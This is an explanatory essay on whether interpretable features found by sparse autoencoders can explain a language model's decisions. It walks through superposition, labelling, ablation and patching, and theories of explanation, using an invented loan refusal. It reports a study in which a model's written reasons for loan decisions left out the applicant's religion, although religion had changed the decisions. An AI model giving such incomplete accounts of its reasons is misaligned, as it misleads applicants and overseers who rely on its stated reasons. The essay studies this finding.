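# Can Interpretable Features Explain an AI Model's Decisions?

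## Features, activations and the decisions to be explained

Interpretable features are patterns in a neural network's internal activity that researchers take to represent recognisable things, such as a language, a city or a kind of financial risk. The field of mechanistic interpretability uses them to try to explain what a network does by the computation inside it. An older approach studies the network from outside, by changing the input, observing how the output changes, and reading any reasons the network produces in words. The difference matters in practice because networks now take part in decisions about people. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), by two researchers at the bank Barclays, lists credit scoring and fraud detection among the tasks for which financial institutions use AI models, often without being able to see how the models reach their results.

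### From input to output

A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations. A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads mix in information from other tokens, and simple units called neurons transform the result. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. If the text is a loan application that ends with a request for a decision, the answer depends on whether "approve" or "refuse" has the higher score.

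The list of numbers at any one point in this chain is an activation. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that the activation after the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 entries. The model computes a new list for every token, so an application of 500 tokens produces more than a million numbers at that layer alone. Anyone who runs the model can print all of them and check each multiplication by hand.

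The printout would still explain nothing to a person. Suppose the 1,107th entry is 0.83. The number has no unit, and its effect on the output depends on the other 2,303 entries. People also cannot learn the meaning of whole activations case by case, because the space of possible activations grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, concludes that people can understand such a space only if it can be divided into components that they can understand one at a time. Any such division is called a decomposition, and finding a good one is difficult.

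### Mixed neurons and superposition

The obvious component to try first is the neuron, whose output on a given token is a single number. Some neurons are easy to interpret, such as those in image networks that respond to curves and little else. Others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and they found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a web server. An explanation that cites a polysemantic neuron is of little use, because a high output doesn't show which of the neuron's triggers was present.

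The best-known account of why this happens is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out in detail. It starts from the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that an activation $x$ is a weighted sum of directions $d_i$, with weights $f_i$ for how strongly each feature is present:

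$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons if their directions overlap slightly, and each neuron will take part in many features. This overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others that overlap with it look slightly active too. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are absent on any given input, because overlapping features are then rarely active together.

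Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in small networks. They trained a network to compress five invented features, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) when the network reads either neighbour. It registers at about −0.81 on the other two features, but the network's last step, a function called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The network therefore has to filter out or tolerate only the 0.31 interference. *From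 Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, infers that rare features are the best suited to sharing dimensions in this way, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

These were toy models, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what carries over to real networks. Superposition remains a contested hypothesis. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong explanation even for the mixed neurons that first led researchers to propose it.

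### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

If the hypothesis holds, the features are there but do not line up with neurons, and someone has to find their directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two halves. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give them in the standard form:

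$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It takes an activation $x$ and computes a much longer list $f$, with one value for each feature in the dictionary; the ReLU makes sure that no value is negative. The second is the decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from those values alone. Each column of the matrix $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. The terms written $b$ are constant offsets. Training adjusts all the matrices and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible:

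$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sum of all the feature values, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Having more active features improves the copy, which lowers the first term, but it also raises the second.

When all features but one are held fixed and that feature's direction has length 1, using it at strength $f_i$ changes the loss by $f_i^2 - 2rf_i + \lambda f_i$, where $r$ is the amount of the still unexplained activation that lies along that direction. The loss is lowest at $f_i = r - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $r$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. A feature that would account for too little of the activation is therefore left out, even if it is real. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy of the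 activation. Some researchers limit the number of active features directly. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) keeps only the $k$ largest feature values and sets the rest to zero.

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the team studied one with 4,096 closely. Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that close to 100 features are active at once, on average, in the standard autoencoders of Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google. That is about one in 160 features in a dictionary of 16,384, a common size. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, covers models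 of up to 27 billion parameters.

An autoencoder learns to copy an activation, and its loss contains no term for meaning or for what the first network goes on to do with it. Bricken and colleagues point out that because training ignores a feature's effect on the output, that effect can later serve as an independent check. For the same reason, training does not guarantee that the features that best rebuild an activation are the ones that matter to a decision.

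This process produces features as numbers without names. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages on which it took its highest values and ask a large language model what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, uses this method. Tatsat and Shater searched it for credit risk and found labels such as "issues related to financial risk and assessment". They also tried a second method, in which they asked a Gemma model for the meaning of the word "X" and strengthened one feature at the position of the "X". When they strengthened feature 471, the model described the credit or financial risk of an entity. With either method, the label is a conjecture from a sample of evidence, and Han and colleagues note that different language models often describe the same feature differently.

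### Three ways to intervene

Looking at which features are active is observation. To find out what a component does, researchers change it and see what else changes.

The simplest such intervention is ablation, which removes a component or sets it to a neutral value. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, for example, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs on each pass through a Qwen language model and found that its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

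Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes how a researcher runs the model on a clean input and stores its activations, then runs it on a corrupted input that spoils the answer. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run with one stored activation replacing its counterpart. If this restores the right answer, that activation carried information the answer depended on. Tatsat and Shater patched GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on financial sentences, such as one in which a company with high debt and low cash flow is financially "risky". Patching a few attention heads in layers 8 and 10 did the most to restore the right word.

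Steering means adding a feature to the activations, or turning it up or down, to shift the output. When Tatsat and Shater strengthened feature 471 while a Gemma model rated the sentiment of financial statements, the number of "very positive" statements it rated correctly rose from 654 to 953.

### A refused loan

In an invented example, a lender uses a language model to screen loan applications. One applicant earns 32,000 a year, owes 14,000, has two late card payments on record and asks to borrow 15,000. In a covering letter, the applicant mentions working irregular hospital shifts and moving to the country four years ago. The model outputs "refuse", followed by a sentence saying that the applicant's debts are too high for their income.

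Three people ask why the model made this decision. The applicant wants to know what went wrong and whether they can correct or contest it. The lender's risk officer wants to know whether the model weighs debts and late payments sensibly across thousands of other applications. A regulator wants to know whether the applicant's move from abroad affected the decision.

A feature-level account would explain the decision in terms of parts of the computation. In one possible account, a feature labelled "problems with credit and payments" took a high value on the words about late payments, and a feature labelled "immigration" was also active on the letter. The payments feature strengthened a feature in a later layer that raised the score of "refuse". Ablating the payments feature changes the output to "approve", but ablating the immigration feature does not.

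A behavioural account of the same refusal would cite input variables, which are the facts given to the model, and the model's own words, rather than features. It would report that the model approves if the debts are 9,000 instead of 14,000, that it still refuses without the letter, and that it gave debt as its reason. The two accounts could both be true, but they share almost no vocabulary. The feature-based account describes late payments as a pattern inside the network, while the behavioural account describes a debt that the applicant could pay down.

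A model's stated reasons can leave out a factor that affected its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in a single respect. In one pair, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. The model's written reasons treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a fatal problem in the refusal and a tolerable one in the approval, and never cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. This is good evidence that religion affected the decisions and that the stated reasons left it out, but it does not show how religion had that effect. Arcuschin and colleagues say that tracing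 the causal pathway would take more than tests from outside the model.

Features are supposed to help close that gap, and people in finance have begun to try them. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, a collaboration between the lender Capital One and Northeastern University, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built a tool that plots a feature's value against the probabilities a text classifier assigns to each class. They illustrate it with a news classifier that has a feature for sports statistics. Tatsat and Shater came closer to lending by picking out features that were highly active on biased sentences about borrowers, then computing what share of all the active features on a new text belonged to that group. A line about a single mother with irregular income scored 0.41, and their system flagged it. A neutral line about assessing income and debt-to-income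 ratio scored 0.25, which is lower but still well above zero. The experiment measured the wording of the texts and did not test whether any of those features affected a lending decision, so it could not explain one.

The distinction between the two kinds of account is less sharp than the loan example suggests. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers who ablate, patch or steer a component learn its role by watching what the model then does. The feature-level account above also relied on an observed output, the change to "approve". It differs in its claim that a particular internal pattern, with a particular meaning, helped to produce the refusal.

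That claim raises two questions, and answering one may not settle the other. Do features explain the refusal, in the sense of giving the reasons why this model produced it? If they do, would that explanation give the applicant, the risk officer and the regulator what they are asking for?

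## What it takes to explain a decision

Whether features explain the refused loan depends partly on what an explanation is, and philosophers of science have disagreed about that since at least the 1940s. On some accounts, an explanation should describe the features and their connections, while on others, the applicant's debts and late payments explain the refusal at least as well as anything inside the network.

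### Laws, mechanisms and interventions

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as a logical argument whose conclusion describes the event. The premises include at least one general law and usually some particular conditions. They must be true and testable, and the conclusion must follow from them. Their first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms first and expands, leaving more room for the mercury. Once the mercury warms, it expands more than the glass did and rises. Both the drop and the rise follow from the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about this thermometer.

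Explaining the refusal in this way requires a law about the model, such as that it refuses every applicant who has late payments on record and owes more than 40% of a year's income. The applicant has two late payments and owes 14,000 on an income of 32,000, which is about 44%, so the refusal follows. This explanation uses no features, although a researcher could write a similar law about feature values. But a large network may not follow any short rule without exceptions, and even a true generalisation may be a coincidence. If the model has refused all four dentists who ever applied, "the model refuses dentists" is true so far, but that is not enough to make it a law. Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989) lists the definition of a law among the most vexing problems for this kind of account.

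In an earlier book, *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), Wesley Salmon had replaced derivation with causation in his account of explanation. He held that to explain an event is to show how causal processes and their interactions produced it. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave a related account in 2000, and Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI) applies it to neural networks. On this account, a mechanism consists of entities, such as cells, and the activities through which they bring about changes. An explanation identifies both and shows how their organisation leads from a starting condition to the result.

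The feature-level account of the refusal has this form, since it runs step by step from the payments feature to the score of "refuse". The behavioural account does not describe a mechanism, because it leaves out every step between the debt and the decision. It is less clear whether features are entities in the required sense. Rabiza concedes that the status of network parts is uncertain and assumes that neurons are abstractions of components in the physical hardware. Features from a sparse autoencoder need a further assumption, because a second network picks them out.

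James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) bases explanation on what would have happened if things had been different. One variable explains another if intervening on the first would change the second, provided the intervention affects the second only through the first. Debt then explains the refusal, because the model approves the application if the debts are 9,000. The payments feature also explains it, because ablating that feature changes the output to "approve". The immigration feature was active but does not explain the refusal. This view does not favour features inside the network over input variables, and explanations using each describe the effects of different changes.

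### Contrasts, audiences and goals

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) studies questions of the form "why this rather than that?" In one of its examples, Jones has paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Smith does not. Few people with syphilis develop paresis, but syphilis still explains why Jones rather than Smith has it, if Smith never had syphilis. A good answer cites a cause that was present in one case and had no counterpart in the other.

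Suppose a colleague with the same income and debts as the applicant, but no late payments, got the loan. The late payments explain why the model refused the applicant rather than the colleague. The debts do not, because both people have them. If the comparison is instead with a neighbour who got the loan and has the same income and late payments but owes only 9,000, the debts explain the difference. Both explanations of the refusal are correct. A feature-level account would therefore have to cover the comparison case as well, because a list of the features active on one application does not show which of them were weaker on the other.

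In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen went further and argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the context determines both the alternatives and the kind of factor that counts as relevant. Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson applied this approach to medical AI in *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022). They argued that an explanation is good if it lets a particular audience draw the conclusions it needs for its purpose. A diagram of features might then explain the refusal to the lender's risk officer but not to the applicant.

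Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that if context can make any factor relevant, then the positions of the planets can explain a person's death. A lender could exploit this by giving applicants a fluent but false story that satisfies them. Truth should therefore be a separate condition, and the audience's purpose should determine only which true facts are worth telling.

Most everyday explanations of decisions cite beliefs and goals. If a human loan officer had refused the application, people would say that the officer believed the applicant could not repay and wanted to avoid a loss. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. As List recounts in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), Dennett counted anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system, whatever it was made of. John Zerilli and his colleagues pointed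 out that nobody asks a human decision-maker for a brain scan. Zerilli's later *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022) defends explanations of AI that people can interpret, even if those explanations do not describe how the network computes.

Belief-and-goal explanations work best when the system behaves sensibly. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, a sentence about religion changed a model's decision while the finances stayed the same. The explanation "It believed the applicant could not repay" fits the refusal well, but it gives no reason to expect the model to approve an applicant with the same finances and a different religion. List also notes that many people object to Dennett's test because it seems to make agency depend too much on the interpreter.

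### True, complete and still a poor answer

The printout of every number in the network is accurate and complete, and anyone could recompute the refusal from it, but it buries the few relevant facts in irrelevant ones. *Reductionism and the nature of psychology* (Putnam, 1973) illustrates this problem with a board that has a square hole and a round hole, each 1 inch across. A square peg slightly narrower than 1 inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. The explanation is geometrical. The peg's diagonal, about 1.41 times its side, is too wide for the round hole, and neither the peg nor the board bends. Someone who knew the position of every particle in both could, in principle, deduce the same result, but Putnam denied that the deduction would explain it, because the relevant facts would be buried in the same way.

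In *Putnam on reductionism*, Lugg replied that one could equally say the deduction explains the result but isn't revealing. The distinction matters little to the refused applicant, who gets no usable answer either way.

Besides being short, the geometrical explanation would hold for a peg of wood or steel, however its particles were arranged, as long as the peg kept its shape. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance, meaning that once the higher-level facts are fixed, further differences at the lower level don't change the result. The lower level still affects whether higher-level generalisations are true. If human brains were sufficiently different, for example, the generalisations of psychology would be false. Features can explain a refusal as the peg's shape explains the result only if, once the feature values are fixed, the remaining detail in the activations makes no difference to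 whether the model refuses.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps that transform them, and the implementation level covers how a physical device carries out those steps. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) place the multiplications in a neural network at the implementation level, where researchers already know essentially everything. A full trace of those multiplications is a formal proof that the input leads to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation" and consider it a poor one because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

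A feature-level account of the refusal belongs to Marr's algorithmic level. If the features are real and the labels are right, it improves on the trace in the same way that an explanation by shape improves on one by particles. But the applicant could still make Putnam's complaint about this account. If they need to know that debts of 9,000 would have led to an approval, a diagram of forty features may make that fact almost as hard to find as the printout did.

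### Explaining, predicting and justifying

The three people asking about the loan also differ in how much they want explained. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) uses the standard terms "local" for explanations of single outputs and "global" for explanations about the whole model. It adds "holistic" for explanations that capture the model's entire functional structure. A chart of how the approval rate falls as debt rises is global but not holistic, because it doesn't show how the model produces the pattern.

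The applicant wants a local explanation and the risk officer wants at least a global one. Neither can replace the other. A model might generally weigh late payments heavily but have refused this applicant because of an odd phrase in the covering letter. A correct account of one refusal may also describe a path through the network that the model rarely uses. The regulator needs both, because a single refusal could depend on the applicant's move from abroad even if applicants from abroad do no worse on average.

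Success at predicting a model's outputs is good evidence for an explanation of them, but it is not enough to establish one. Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event has already happened, but few philosophers now accept this. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. Similarly, if people who apply after midnight were nearly always short of money, the time of the application would predict refusals well, even if the model never received it. People also often explain events that they could not have predicted. When a tyre bursts and a car overturns, most people accept the burst tyre as the explanation, although many cars with burst tyres stay upright. Hempel and Oppenheim discussed this case and called the explanation incomplete.

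A justification gives reasons why a decision is a good one, but these may not be the reasons the model made it. Suppose a model refuses a loan and cites the applicant's debts. If the applicant can't afford the loan, the lender can justify refusing it. But the model may have refused because the applicant had moved from abroad. The statement about debts would then justify the refusal but give a false explanation of it. An accurate explanation can also show that the model had no good reason for its decision.

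### The argument that features explain

The most developed philosophical case for explaining AI from the inside comes from two sources. Kästner and Crook argue that explainable AI needs mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it can succeed, because networks already contain explanations. Together their arguments run as follows:

1. People who rely on a model in high-stakes settings need to know how it works as a whole, so that they can anticipate what it will do with unfamiliar inputs.
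2. Methods that explain outputs one context at a time cannot give them this knowledge.
3. Training organises a network into parts with distinct functions, and researchers can find those parts by experiment.
4. The working of those parts is an implicit explanation of the output, which researchers can extract.
5. People can understand what the researchers extract.

If all five are true, describing the right parts and how they interact explains what a model does. Features are candidates for those parts, though neither argument depends on sparse autoencoders in particular.

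The claim that people need to know how the whole model works is the easiest to doubt. Pilots and doctors rely on devices and drugs whose workings they could not describe, because others have tested them. Kästner and Crook reply that nobody can test a model on every possible input, and that laypeople's trust often depends on believing that someone understands the system deeply. They also accept that such understanding may be worth the effort only in high-stakes cases. Even then, their argument applies mainly to the risk officer, since an applicant contesting one refusal does not obviously need a theory of the whole model.

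Kästner and Crook's main example of the limits of context-by-context methods is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the influential part of the image would point to the label but not explain why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers found neurons inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. The example shows that internal knowledge can suggest what to test. External methods might still generalise, because anyone who thinks of putting a label on an apple can reveal the weakness without looking inside CLIP. Arcuschin and colleagues likewise found a general tendency in loan decisions without looking inside any model.

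The evidence that networks have separable parts is most detailed for the image model Inception v1. Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues studied the neurons in its first five layers that seemed to detect curves. The team generated images that strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons into families, and traced the connections between them back to the input. They used artificial images to rule out that the neurons detected only a few particular curved objects. Finally, one team member used the team's explanation to set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, and it responded much like the original. The original circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe how it works. It combines simple filters into lines and lines into curves.

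Rebuilding part of a network from its explanation is a severe test, and passing it is strong evidence about curves. A loan decision is much harder to explain because it may draw on reading, arithmetic and social associations at once, and the network may not process these separately. Kästner and Crook answer that researchers have advantages that neuroscientists lack, such as complete access to the weights and freedom to run any experiment. But they accept that networks can be more or less decomposable, and that researchers can only learn how decomposable a given network is by seriously trying to decompose it.

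### Explanations inside the network

The boldest of the five premises is that a network contains an implicit explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal version of this explanation the "ur-explanation". It explains a model's behaviour in terms of its learned representations and the computations it performs on them. This gives researchers a standard against which to compare other explanations. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer, $s_i$, are close to the model's actual activations, $x_i$, on the inputs in question. This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs.

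They also set four conditions for an explanation to belong to mechanistic interpretability:

- It must be model-level, which means that it concerns the network itself and not the software around it.
- It must be ontic, which means that it cites only real entities. Their counterexample is a pen that falls because the aether pushed a bottle into it.
- It must be causal-mechanistic, with a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" cites something real but gives no steps.
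- It must be falsifiable, so that a test could show it to be wrong.

The first condition limits what such an explanation can cover. If the lender's software runs the model five times and takes the majority answer, or looks up a credit file before running it, part of the reason for the refusal lies outside the network.

To support the premise, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument, which Hilary Putnam and others used to defend the reality of things like electrons. If scientific theories were far from the truth, their success at predicting new results would be a miracle. Networks also succeed on data they have never seen, so their representations probably correspond to real structure in the world. Similarly, if an explanation of a network keeps predicting the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm its claims about what those activations represent, it would be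 a strange coincidence for the explanation to be wrong.

One good reply is that an internal process is not yet an explanation. A heart contains everything that makes it beat, but we wouldn't say it contains an explanation of its beating until someone has understood it. Another is that the definition of faithfulness, taken alone, would give the straightforward explanation a perfect score, because the numbers in a complete trace match the model's activations exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this result by requiring a compact account at the algorithmic level, so the compactness requirement has to exclude much of what faithfulness seemed to exclude. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but whether a network has one correct set of parts is a separate and disputed question.

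Explaining a decision also requires that people can understand what researchers find. A network might depend on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to its computation but which no human could understand. Their "principle of explanatory optimism" says that humans can understand everything important in such a system or, in a weaker form, most of it. They call it a conjecture and offer no argument for it, although they consider at least the weak form essential to the field. Kästner and Crook are more confident, because scientists have often had to invent concepts for unfamiliar things and have usually succeeded. That is a reason to try, but it doesn't guarantee that people will be able to understand any particular decision.

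### Choosing between explanations

An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be worse than a rival. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research groups that studied the same model on the same task and gave contradictory explanations that both looked valid. To help decide such cases, they collect explanatory virtues, which they take to be signs of truth. Some concern fit with data, such as accuracy on existing observations and fruitfulness on new ones. Others concern the explanation itself, regardless of the data, and include consistency, simplicity, an appeal to general laws, and precision, meaning how many possibilities the explanation rules out.

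The virtue they call co-explanation measures how well an explanation $E$ ties separate observations together:

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E) \cdots P(x_n \mid E)}$$

An explanation might give each of two refusals a probability of 0.5 but imply that the model must treat both applications alike. The probability of both refusals is then 0.5, compared with 0.25 if they were independent, so the score is $\log 2$. An explanation that treats the refusals as independent scores zero.

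Another virtue of an explanation is being hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by subtracting its complexity, $k(E)$, from the logarithm of its accuracy, and call it hard to vary if no small change would raise the score. Someone might say that the payments feature causes refusals, then add "except for nurses" and "except in March" as exceptions turn up. Each addition increases $k(E)$, so it raises the score only if the logarithm of accuracy increases by more.

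By these standards, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate features from sparse autoencoders as only moderately causal-mechanistic and only moderately hard to vary. Some features help rebuild an activation but have little effect on what the model does next, so they act as free parameters. Researchers can also enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Circuits, which also describe the connections between components, rate higher on both counts but do poorly at unifying different behaviours. A weakness of the standards is that they include simplicity, which is not obviously a sign of truth. Van Fraassen regarded simplicity as a practical advantage that makes a theory more convenient to use but no more likely to be correct.

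### Whether an explanation has to be true

Any feature-level account that a person can read will leave things out and get some things slightly wrong. The autoencoder's copy of an activation is approximate, and a five-word label simplifies what a feature responds to. Hempel and Oppenheim require the premises of an explanation to be true, but physicists explain why squeezing a gas raises its pressure with a model that falsely assumes molecules take up no space and do not attract one another.

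Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), argues that simplified models of AI systems can give understanding in the same way. A deliberate falsehood can help by removing factors that do not matter, so that the causal pattern is easier to see. Emily Sullivan agrees that a simplification can be false without being a problem, but asks for evidence that a given one is harmless. In *SIDEs* (2024), she examined popular methods that rank input variables by importance or report what change would have altered a decision, and found that they can fail as idealisations and mislead people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ontic condition is stricter than either view because it excludes useful fictions from mechanistic interpretability.

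Fleisher and Sullivan have the stronger argument, as long as someone checks each simplification against the question being asked. Suppose that the immigration feature has an effect on the score of "refuse" that is too small to change this decision. The risk officer can ignore the feature when tracing what determined the decision. But a diagram that leaves it out would mislead a regulator who wants to know whether the applicant's move from abroad had any influence.

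### Five tests for a feature-level explanation

The theories disagree about what an explanation is, but between them they supply a set of demands that a feature-level explanation of a decision should meet:

1. The features must represent what their labels describe. If the "problems with credit and payments" feature also responds to words about hospital shifts, the account of the refusal may be wrong from its first step.
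2. The features must have helped to cause the decision. Being active while the model made it is not enough.
3. There must be a good reason to divide the network into these features and not into others that would support a different story.
4. The features must cover enough of the computation that the omitted part would not change the answer. If the applicant's move from abroad affected the decision through something the autoencoder failed to capture, a clean result for the immigration feature would be false reassurance.
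5. The explanation must answer the question that the person asked, including the comparison they had in mind. An applicant who wants to know why a colleague got the loan needs to hear about a difference between the two applications.

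## What a feature represents

Suppose a feature labeled "financial distress" in the lender's model took a high value on the refused application. Anyone who says the model refused because it detected financial distress is assuming the label is right, but the feature might respond to the word "late" or to bad news of any kind.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the streets are the content. Williams and colleagues point out that AI researchers use "feature" for both. It sometimes means a neuron or a direction in the space of activations, and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment.

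This ambiguity makes it easy to draw a conclusion about the content from a finding about the vehicle. If ablating the feature changes "refuse" to "approve", the experiment shows that an internal pattern affected the decision. Saying that *financial distress* affected the decision adds a claim about content, which the ablation did not test. The result would have been the same if the pattern stood for the word "late". The reverse inference is also a mistake, because a model may be very good at telling distressed borrowers from others without using this feature.

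Philosophers disagree about what makes a pattern represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. Williams and colleagues list several candidates, including the inputs that trigger the pattern, the outputs it leads to, the training examples, and its relations to other patterns. Most automated labels are based only on the inputs that trigger the pattern.

### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

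The information that activations $h$ carry about a property $Z$ is the amount by which knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

If half of all applicants are in financial distress, the uncertainty about each one, $H(Z)$, is 1 bit. Suppose the feature is active for 90% of the distressed applicants and 10% of the others. Knowing whether it is active then lowers the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits, so the feature carries about 0.53 bits of information about distress. In practice, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and check whether it succeeds on new inputs.

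This condition is easy to meet. A feature for the word "overdue" also carries information about financial distress, because people in distress use the word more often. Harding therefore also requires that the model's output get worse when an intervention removes the information about distress without changing the rest of the activation. Such an intervention is hard to make because one activation carries information about many properties.

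The model's use of a feature must also depend on the feature's content. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of someone using a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk. The map affects the milk, but what it depicts is irrelevant. Likewise, ablating a feature could change the model's answer by disturbing the computation in a way unrelated to debt. Better evidence would be that strengthening the feature makes the model treat a sound borrower as a struggling one, across many differently worded applications. Yetman adds that the resulting behaviour need not be successful. Someone who holds the map upside down still uses its content, even though they will reliably get lost. A model could represent financial distress accurately and still respond to it badly, for example by approving the applicants least able to repay.

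Misrepresentation matters because people mostly ask for explanations when they suspect a mistake. Suppose a loan applicant sells distressed leather jackets, and the feature is active on that phrase. The feature could represent financial distress and be wrong about this applicant, or it could represent the word "distressed" and be correct. On Harding's account, which one it represents depends on what the rest of the network does. If later layers process the jacket seller as a poor credit risk, the feature has misrepresented the applicant. A label widened to cover every input that activates the feature, such as "financial distress or distressed leather", can never be wrong, so it can't explain an error.

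### How researchers make and score labels

Few projects test any of this for each feature, because a dictionary can contain hundreds of thousands of them. Instead, researchers use language models to check the labels as well as to write them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, a November 2026 study of how this process fails, used a typical version:

1. For each feature, they collected 20 passages on which it was active, five from each of four bands of strength.
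2. Three language models separately wrote a label from such passages.
3. A language model then acted as scorer. It received a label and tried to tell the passages that activate the feature from randomly chosen ones that do not. The share it gets right is the detection score.
4. In a second test, called fuzzing, the scorer saw passages with certain words marked and judged whether those were the words that activated the feature.
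5. A third score needed no scorer. It measured whether the label was closer in meaning to the activating passages than to the others.

One label in the fuzzing prompt from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) is about American football positions, specifically the tight end. In one example the marked words are "tight end", which fit the label. In another, a sentence about coaches, the marked words are "about" and "men", which don't fit. On all three scores, guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect label gives 1.

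A label can score highly even if the feature misses many passages about the labelled concept, because the comparison passages are random and very few of them concern that concept. Suppose one passage in 500 is about financial distress and the feature is active on only half of those. Only about one in 1,000 of the passages where the feature is inactive would then be about financial distress, so the label would score almost perfectly.

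The scores also don't measure whether a label applies to only one feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found that the ten most common labels covered 38.9% of the labelled features it examined. The label "financial terms" could score well for each of forty features, even if one responds to interest rates and another to bankruptcies.

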